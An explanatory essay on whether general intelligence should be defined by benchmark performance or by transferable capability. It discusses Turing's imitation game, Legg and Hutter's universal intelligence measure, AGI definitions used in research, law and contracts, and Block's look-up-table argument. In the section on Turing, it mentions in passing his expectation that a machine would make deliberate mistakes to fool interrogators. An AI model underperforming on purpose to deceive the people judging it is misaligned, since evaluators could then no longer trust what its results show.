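# Can General Intelligence Be Defined by Task Performance, or Does It Require Transferable Capability?

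## What does it mean to call an intelligence general?

People call an intelligence general when it can handle many kinds of problems rather than just one. A chess program only plays chess, and a translation program only translates. A person who can do neither may still learn both, and can already cook, argue and fill in a tax form. Psychologists have studied this breadth in people for more than a century, and AI researchers have made it a goal for machines under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nearly everyone agrees that generality involves breadth, but they disagree about what that breadth consists of.

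The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it describes. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 paper that attracted little notice. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls how it came up again. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to about 2002 and the book to 2005, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, gives 2001 and 2007. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, the common factor behind people's scores on many different mental tests. He was less happy with "general", since no real intelligence is good at every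 kind of problem.

The two early definitions emphasized different things. Gubrud's definition required systems to be usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind, which mainly concerns the range of work they can do. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book also required a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

### Two systems with the same score

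A *task* is a problem with a stated way of judging success. *Performance* is how well a system actually does on given tasks under given conditions. *Capability* is what it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has tested it. A chess master with a fever may lose to a club player despite still having the capability to win. *Transfer* is using what a system learned on some tasks to succeed on different ones, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly.

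A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A *profile* is a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, which a single total can hide. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, on ten areas worth ten points each. Its total was 57, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

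There are two answers to the question of what makes an intelligence general. The first, the *performance definition*, is that a system is general if it does well on enough different tasks, and nothing more is required. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) defend a version of this in *On the Measure of a Model*. They deny that intelligence is what enables generality, and they identify generality with the measurable breadth and reliability of performance over many tasks.

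The second answer, the *capability definition*, is that generality belongs to the capacities that produce a system's outputs. IEEE's reference page *Artificial general intelligence* describes AGI this way, as competence that carries over to tasks and domains beyond the ones a system's makers prepared it for. Under this definition, good performance is evidence of general intelligence, but that evidence can be misleading.

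Suppose two systems, A and B, each solve 90 of the 100 tasks on a benchmark. Testers then give both 100 tasks of other kinds, which neither was trained on. A solves 85 of these and B solves 12. Was B as general as A when their scores were equal?

A defender of the capability definition will say no. When the first results came in, A already had whatever let it solve the 85, and B already lacked it, even though their scores were equal. The drawback of this answer is that someone could know all of a system's results so far and still be wrong about how general it is. The defender also needs to describe A's capacity independently of its later successes, or at least give some way of looking for it before the further tasks arrive. If the capacity is only "whatever makes A succeed on further tasks", it doesn't explain why A succeeds on them.

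A defender of the performance definition has two options. She can tie generality to the tasks tested so far. On that view, B was exactly as general as A over the first hundred tasks and is much less general over all two hundred, where A scores 175 and B scores 102. The first assessment was correct, but the view has the awkward result that B became less general without itself changing. Alternatively, she can say that the relevant range of tasks was always wider than the benchmark and that the first hundred were a poor sample of it. This gives the natural verdict that B was never as general as A. But it also means B fell short before anyone had set the further tasks, so the definition depends on how B *would* have done on them, which is capability in the sense given above.

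The second option brings the performance definition much closer to its rival than it first looked, but the two remain distinct. A defender of the performance definition can still hold that generality is nothing more than the whole pattern of actual and possible successes, while her opponent holds that something in A explains the pattern and that this something is the general intelligence. They disagree about whether the explanation belongs in the definition.

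If A's developers had trained it on every one of the further kinds of task, its score of 85 would show wide coverage but perhaps no transfer. The scores also measure only what each system did without practice. If B's score rose from 12 to 80 after a day's instruction, while A never improved at anything, many people would want to reconsider which was more general.

### What it is, how to detect it, and how much is human-level

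The question about A and B was about what general intelligence *is*. People often confuse this with the questions of how to detect general intelligence and how much of it counts as human-level.

People who disagree about how to define general intelligence can still agree about how to detect it, since both sides need good tests. Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their tasks private, because a system that has already seen the solutions can score well without being generally intelligent. Secrecy alone would not have separated A from B, however, because B may have been able to solve new tasks of the same kinds as the first hundred without having seen the solutions. The first test lacked variety, which Burnell and colleagues also recommend, with several tasks for each ability that differ in structure and format. A more varied test would have exposed B sooner, but people could still have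 disagreed about whether the score was generality itself or a sign of it.

Human-level performance is harder to separate from generality, because "human-level" sounds like a definition. Suppose that a typical adult solves 95 of the 200 tasks. Then B, with 102, is above the human level on the total, even though it failed 88 of the second hundred. A mind that could learn any subject, but slowly and never very well, would be general while falling short of human level. Goertzel draws the same distinction when he separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

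*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the point more sharply, arguing that "human-level" is "not a definitional criterion but a sociological comparison" because there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare people with machines, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of time and resources. This seems right about what the phrase can define, but researchers can still make the comparison precise by specifying the people and the conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. Researchers would then report, for each ability separately, the share of those people the system outperforms. A system in B's position could not use high scores in some abilities to offset a very low score in another.

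### Four families of definitions

Current definitions of AGI use different criteria. Kriuk (2026) sorts them into four families in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* and finds a weakness in each.

The first family of definitions counts the tasks a system can do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grades systems by how well and how widely they perform, also belongs here. These definitions are attractive because anyone can observe success on a task. Kriuk worries that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting such a definition without having the quality it was meant to capture. B might even qualify if the first hundred tasks happened to cover most paid work.

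Definitions in the second family are based on what a system can *learn* to do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. The best-known definition of this kind, François Chollet's, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The scores of A and B do not show which is more general in this sense. Testers would have to let both systems practise and measure how fast they improved. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) see this approach as an advantage, because speed of adaptation gives researchers something definite to measure, whereas a definition based on completed tasks commits them to an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Kriuk is less sure that speed of adaptation is definite,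 and asks whether a system learns when a user puts a few worked examples in its instructions, or only when engineers retrain it.

A third approach is to list abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...", which they divide into ten areas taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but not the same ones. Mathematics and literacy each make up a tenth of the first list but are not separate entries on the second, which includes social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. The mismatch supports Kriuk's complaint that such lists are never complete. Under this approach, whether A beats B depends on whether the further hundred tasks require abilities on the list.

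The last family of definitions is based on a single underlying mechanism, such as one general method of inferring patterns from data, or a "world model" with which a system predicts the results of its actions. Applying such a definition to A and B would require looking inside them. Kriuk objects that the proposed mechanisms tend to be impossible to compute, impossible to verify or too abstract for any evidence to count against them.

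The task-counting family fits the performance definition, and the learning and mechanism families fit the capability definition. List-based definitions can fit either one. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how it does so, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system has the underlying abilities or compensates for lacking them. Some definitions are hard to classify. *What General Intelligence Requires* presents Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence as a capability-focused account, but Goldfeder and colleagues criticise it for stressing ability over adaptability.

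### What depends on the choice

For researchers, a definition of general intelligence is partly a goal. A laboratory that aims for breadth of performance can make progress by training its system on each new kind of task as it comes up, but if the aim is learning, this looks more like a way of avoiding the problem of building a system that learns well. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as the field's goal and judge systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how wide a range they can learn.

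Legislators have also had to choose. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Union's law covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a shortcut, an explanatory clause treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on a large amount of data. This is only a rough answer to the detection question, because A and B could have the same number of parameters.

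In the United States, a 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill therefore covers what a system could do after easy modification as well as what it has already shown. The required level of capability is less clear. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability and doesn't mention those that only match it. This difference could greatly affect which systems are banned. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would already cover systems people use today.

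Money has also depended on the definition. For years, Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that their agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. B could pass that test if its hundred kinds of task were the lucrative ones. Microsoft (2025) announced terms under which OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until a panel of experts verified AGI. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison takes as the end of the clause.

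OpenAI's president said that its Astra model could qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Whether he was right depends on the definition of AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim against different definitions. The claim was that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it passed under a performance definition but failed under definitions based on human ability tests and on skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was too little evidence about replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the results illustrate how the answer depends on the definition more than they prove it.

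Forecasts have the same problem. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys, now a few years old, with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116.

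## What is the case for defining general intelligence by performance?

Forecasts, laws and contracts that depend on what "AGI" means benefit from a definition that people can apply without first agreeing on what a mind is. Performance definitions are meant to allow this by setting aside potentially endless arguments about what lies behind a system's successes. The idea is much older than the term AGI and began with a proposal about conversation.

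### Conversation in place of a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one he considered closely related and much less ambiguous. He thought that defining "machine" and "think" by how people use the words would turn the original question into an opinion poll.

Turing's replacement question is about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before.

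Turing saw two advantages in the imitation game. Typing hides the players' bodies and voices, so the game tests intellectual abilities rather than physical ones. An interrogator can also bring up almost any subject, and Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. This breadth connects the game to general intelligence, although he did not use that phrase. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after its title. He still finds it natural to read Turing as saying that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances.

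The game also tests for resemblance to people, which is a drawback. A machine that did arithmetic perfectly would give itself away, so Turing expected a good player to make mistakes on purpose. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could lose. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. Success in the game would therefore be much stronger evidence about whether a machine can think than failure would.

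Turing's reply to an objection about consciousness has lasted longer. In a lecture he quotes, Professor Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, you could only know that a machine or another person thinks by being that machine or person. People avoid this problem by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

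The comparison with an oral examination supports the performance definition less than it seems to. Examiners ask follow-up questions because a memorised answer and an understood one can be word for word the same. They may only want to know whether the student could answer further questions, or they may want to know about whatever would enable her to answer them. Turing did not need to choose between these aims, because he thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and was offering a substitute for a definition.

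Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. It took longer, but machines have now done much better. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a March 2025 study there, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Still, five minutes of conversation covers very little, and an interrogator who wants to tell a person from a machine has no particular reason to test for breadth.

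### Every environment at once

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that did not depend on human judges or on resemblance to humans. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned each part of this sentence into mathematics:

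$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, which can be anything that takes in the history so far and chooses a next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, an exam or a maze. It fixes how likely each observation and reward is, given everything that has happened so far.
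- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in binary digits (bits), of the shortest program that specifies it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which the authors call the reference machine.
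- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula needs weights because the set E is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well where patterns are simple, which raises its score under the formula.

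A toy example with only three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. In the second, it guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads, and the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. The third is chess. Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 6 bits long (real ones would be far longer), and a perfect record in any of them earns a total reward of 1. One agent is a simple learner that soon finds the best policy in the first two environments but loses every game of chess. The other is a chess program that wins every game but can do nothing else.

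| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Two coins | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 5/16 (about 0.31) | 1/64 (about 0.016) |

The learner scores twenty times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, the same way. They rank it below a program that merely keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They are less sure how humans would rank. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with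 it.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter had defended the definition despite this problem by comparing intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. It is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that every test will be incomplete. By the same reasoning, a system that passes every existing benchmark may still have low universal intelligence.

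This is why the measure is hard to classify. It is a performance definition because it counts only reward. But it counts reward in environments that the agent has never entered and never will. This matches the performance theorist's second option for systems A and B, which was to say that the relevant tasks always went beyond the benchmark. The agent also has to learn in order to score well, because it starts out ignorant of its environment.

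The formula leaves out how the agent works, and Legg and Hutter defend this omission. They argue that any inner quality someone thinks intelligence requires, such as understanding, either affects performance in some well-defined environment or doesn't. If it does, Υ already reflects it, because Υ covers all such environments. If it doesn't, they consider it of no practical concern and doubt that anyone could even say what it was. They apply the same argument to consciousness, creativity and emotion, without denying that these exist.

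This is the best argument for a performance definition in any of these works, and it doesn't depend on the formula's details. However, it relies on a step from "makes no difference to performance" to "is of no practical concern", which people who want to build useful machines can easily accept. Someone who wants to know what intelligence *is* could accept everything up to that point and reply that engineers' practical concerns don't settle the question.

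### Who chooses the weights?

A more technical problem is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on its language, and one language could have a one-word command for something that takes pages in another. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case has chess built in. Specifying chess now takes 1 bit, while the alternating game takes 5 and the coin game 6. The chess program's total rises to 1/2 and the learner's falls to about 0.04, which reverses their ranking although neither agent has changed.

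Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. By a known theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how little the theorem guarantees in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which calls Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

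In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. This environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and all the others share the remaining 0.1%. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate version of the measure. But every agent now scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. With weights of this sort, Leike and Hutter can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, down almost to zero. A related construction puts an agent that does nothing close to the top.

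Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternatives. An unweighted comparison of this kind therefore cannot rank one agent as more intelligent than another.

The reference machines in these proofs are contrived, and their inventors describe them as unnatural. The results don't show that the ranking of a chess program and a simple learner would change between two machines that a computer scientist might actually choose. But defending the claim of universality this way requires defining what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller attempted this by looking for a stable average over all machines, and found that none exists. Requiring that the chosen machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone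 must still choose the standard machine.

Legg and Hutter's measure therefore covers a universal range of environments, but its ranking of agents is not universal, because it depends on which environments are given more weight. Occam's razor does not settle the weights, since what counts as simple varies with the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity at all. These objections don't refute performance definitions, but anyone who proposes one has to choose the weights and defend them. The more practical definitions base their weights on human life.

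### Tasks that matter to people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their *Levels of AGI* framework in 2023, after examining nine earlier definitions and case studies. The framework is a grid that classifies systems by performance, meaning how they compare with people at a given task, and by generality. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

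The six levels of performance range from no AI at level 0 to superhuman at level 5, where a system outperforms everyone. A version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets the threshold for level 4 at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It places Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at that level, but only as narrow systems.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the principles of Morris and colleagues, who want to judge systems by their capabilities rather than the processes behind them. They do not require a system to be conscious. They also do not require it to be in use, since legal or ethical obstacles could prevent the deployment of a very capable system. The tasks should have some real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic. General systems must also manage tasks such as learning new skills, so the performance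 definition includes, as a task, part of what the capability definition requires.

The grid handles performance better than breadth, for which it has only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports criticism of the grid by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who propose five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as a kind, which is the same problem as choosing weights. Depending on that decision, a system that has mastered forty sorts of office work could be broader or narrower than one that has mastered a single skill in each of ten unrelated fields.

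Morris and colleagues leave processes out because nobody can yet measure them well enough. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they allow that processes could enter a later definition if researchers who study the insides of AI models find a way to measure them. Legg and Hutter would leave processes out even if they could be measured well.

OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work, so it weights tasks by what the economy pays for them. Employers and customers already judge whether that work is good enough, and AI researchers can't change wages to make their own systems look better. The definition also tracks whether machines could replace most workers, which people have good reason to care about.

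The definition is an odd account of general intelligence because it depends on prices, which change partly because of what machines can do. If a system makes translation almost free, translation may shrink as a share of economically valuable work, and the system then gets less credit for the same skill. Comforting a friend or learning an instrument for pleasure doesn't count unless somebody pays for it. The definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which excludes one that could do any job but waits for instructions. Waiting seems to have more to do with how a system operates than with how broad its intelligence is.

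### The argument from how we judge people

The most direct recent argument for judging machines by their performance appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim earlier, comparing these models to the ENIAC of 1945, a slow and unreliable machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work in philosophy, offered more of an argument, which can be set out in steps.

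1. Human beings have general intelligence, even though no individual is free of error or competent at everything.
2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. We don't look inside their heads first.
3. To be consistent, we should accept the same kind of evidence from machines and should not demand more of them than we demand of people.
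4. This evidence comes in tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery.
5. By early 2026 the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than that.
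6. These models therefore have general intelligence.

Much of the article defends the third step by separating what intelligence requires from what people happen to have. Johnson lists four things the authors consider inessential: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design, and abilities beyond the human. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't. The authors regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it, which puts them at odds with OpenAI's definition. They treat the ability to learn from little data the same way, although it could matter a great deal if intelligence is defined by capability.

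They also deny that general intelligence requires agency. Present models mostly act only when a user sets them a task, but so would an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when consulted. Will Conner, in a comment on Daily Nous, finds this argument much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. But transfer doesn't depend on forming goals. An oracle could use what it knows about rivers to answer a question about traffic without having any goals of its own. The Oracle example is therefore a good reply to the claim that general intelligence requires autonomy, but it doesn't address the claim that it requires transfer.

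Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require a body. Their examples are a disembodied alien that communicates by radio, a brain in a vat, and Stephen Hawking, who in later life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and was plainly an agent. He adds that the usual reason for requiring a body is that intelligence involves responding to feedback from one's surroundings. Requiring feedback is more reasonable, but it does not really require a body. A program that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again also gets feedback, and testers can see how well it responds.

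Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found a more serious problem in the same passage. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It then attributes "an anthropocentric bias" to critics who point out that some of these tasks involve moving around in the physical world, even though its own standard is a human one. Story says the radio alien may well be intelligent, but by the article's definition it would lack *general* intelligence if it lacked some core human abilities.

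The authors could say that controlling one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for the exception. Either answer would need a principle for deciding which human abilities a general intelligence may lack. The alien example doesn't provide one, because we judge the alien intelligent without comparing it to humans on any task. Story's objection weakens the reply about embodiment more than the numbered argument, which never mentions aliens. Restricting the conclusion to tasks that a person can do through text and speech would only make it somewhat less dramatic. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another shift in the article, from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with grander associations. This objection is part of a wider charge that people are redefining AGI to suit current systems.

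A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complains that the comparison unfairly favors AI systems. They have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so perhaps they should have to match a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. Legg and Hutter had already given a good answer to this kind of objection. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it *more* intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Resources matter to how efficient an intelligence is, but one that uses a lot of them may still be general.

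### Does the argument support a definition?

Even if all six steps are correct, it doesn't follow that general intelligence consists in performing well. According to the second step, people *infer* general intelligence from behaviour, and there are two ways to understand what they infer.

People who judge others' intelligence from their behaviour may be inferring how they would behave on other tasks. After hearing a colleague discuss a novel and a tax form, you expect she could also plan a journey. A performance definition allows for this inference, since the tasks you have seen are a sample of all the tasks at which she would succeed. The article's starting definition fits this reading.

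Alternatively, they may be making an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. You conclude that your colleague understands tax forms because this explains why her answers keep coming out right. On this reading, general intelligence explains the performance, so it can't be the same thing as the performance, just as an infection isn't the same thing as the fever it causes. Much of their language fits this reading. They write about inferring understanding from behaviour, and about evidence that accumulates although no single test is definitive. If this is what they mean, they are recommending a behavioural test for a capability, and someone who defines general intelligence as a capability could accept every step of their argument.

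The appeal to consistency has problems on both readings. If people are inferring further performance, they rely on long experience of which human abilities go together. A teenager who wins a mathematics medal can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room. Testers can't assume the same of a machine that wins a medal, so they have to check separately.

If people are inferring an explanation for behaviour, everything they know about the case is relevant, including where the behaviour came from. The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses apples to make this point on Daily Nous. A glance is enough to tell you that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, unless you learn that many people have been working hard to make objects that look like apples. Similarly, we know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, and we know nothing of the kind about our neighbours. On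 Maudlin's view, consistency means using all the evidence in both cases, so the same behaviour can support different conclusions.

This seems right, but it establishes less than Maudlin wants. He holds that the inference to intelligence fails for present computers. To show that, he would need a rival explanation that accounts for their behaviour better. The usual candidate is that models only fill in gaps between examples they have seen, but this has difficulties too. A contributor to Leiter Reports argues that it is very hard to define what counts as filling in gaps for a system trained on much of the internet. The contributor also says that some results would be hard to explain this way, including cases where models pick up new patterns from the text they are given and findings from studies of their internal mechanisms.

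Those studies also weaken the analogy in the second step. We judge our neighbours by their behaviour partly because we have no practical way to examine how they think. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model, though imperfectly, and it would be strange to ignore their findings just because we can't examine a neighbour in the same way.

This argument leads to a performance definition only if we add the premise that nothing matters to general intelligence except actual and possible successes. Chen and colleagues don't need this premise for their conclusion about language models. Legg and Hutter hold something like it, and they would call a machine intelligent even if it found all its answers in a gigantic look-up table. Maudlin regards such a machine as the plainest example of a system with no intelligence at all.

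## Could a system give every right answer and still lack intelligence?

The best-known counterexample to defining intelligence by behaviour is the gigantic look-up table, which Legg and Hutter would call intelligent and Maudlin would not. The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched such a machine in 1956 (Shieber 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). The philosopher Ned Block (1981) later worked out the details in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he argues that the machine would have no intelligence at all, even though it would respond sensibly to everything.

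Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, as opposed to being cleverer than someone else. He doesn't discuss generality by name, but an interrogator could ask his machine about almost anything, so defenders of the performance definition have to decide whether it counts as generally intelligent.

### Improving the behavioural definition

Block starts by strengthening the view he wants to refute. In its crudest form, the view equates intelligence with passing Turing's test, so it can't allow for an intelligent machine failing because of a blown fuse or a stupid one passing by luck. Block therefore revises the view to define intelligence as a disposition to pass the test, which a system can have even if a particular test goes wrong.

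The human judges are another problem, because some might mark down an intelligent machine for seeming mechanical, and others are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines of code from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block drops the judges and requires only that the responses be "sensible", which the behaviourist may define as she likes. The responses must be sensible for anything an interrogator could type, including questions that no interrogator ever thinks of asking.

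Finally, Block replaces the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person isn't disposed to answer anything, and a clever prisoner may pretend to be stupid, but both have the capacity to answer well. He calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli.

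This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence on every possible question. The definition also counts the successes a system would have on untested tasks. A defender of the performance definition needed this to explain why system B was never as general as system A, even when their scores were equal. If Block's machine refutes the improved definition, the performance definition fails even when it counts possible successes as well as actual ones.

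### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A typist can type only so much in that time and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large team that goes through them all and records on tape every one in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. To keep that speaker's personality consistent, the team might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

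The machine only has to search the tape. Suppose the interrogator opens with "Do you like gardening?" The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with this line, picks one at random and types its second line, perhaps "Only the roses." If the interrogator then asks "Which kind?", the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up. Its later answers fit its earlier ones because the team checked each conversation as a whole.

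Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible remark, so that conversations with the same opening share a branch. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table must also store the timing of each reply. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both at the same speed would reveal that the machine was not human.

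The method could also control a robot. If the robot's eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, it could see only finitely many series in an hour, and a team could in principle store an action for each. Block concludes that an unintelligent robot could have every behavioural capacity that people have.

Whatever the interrogator types, the tape contains a sensible reply, so the machine meets the improved definition. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but we can't tell from his games how good he is at chess.

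Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tape and no programmers had ever existed, even though the chess story suggests that its fault is borrowing its intelligence from others. He thinks it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more about what richness is, but he doesn't think his argument requires it, just as we can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one.

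Block calls his conclusion *psychologism*: whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Suppose the vocabulary contains 10,000 words and a conversation is 500 words long. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible strings is

$$10{,}000^{500} = (10^4)^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

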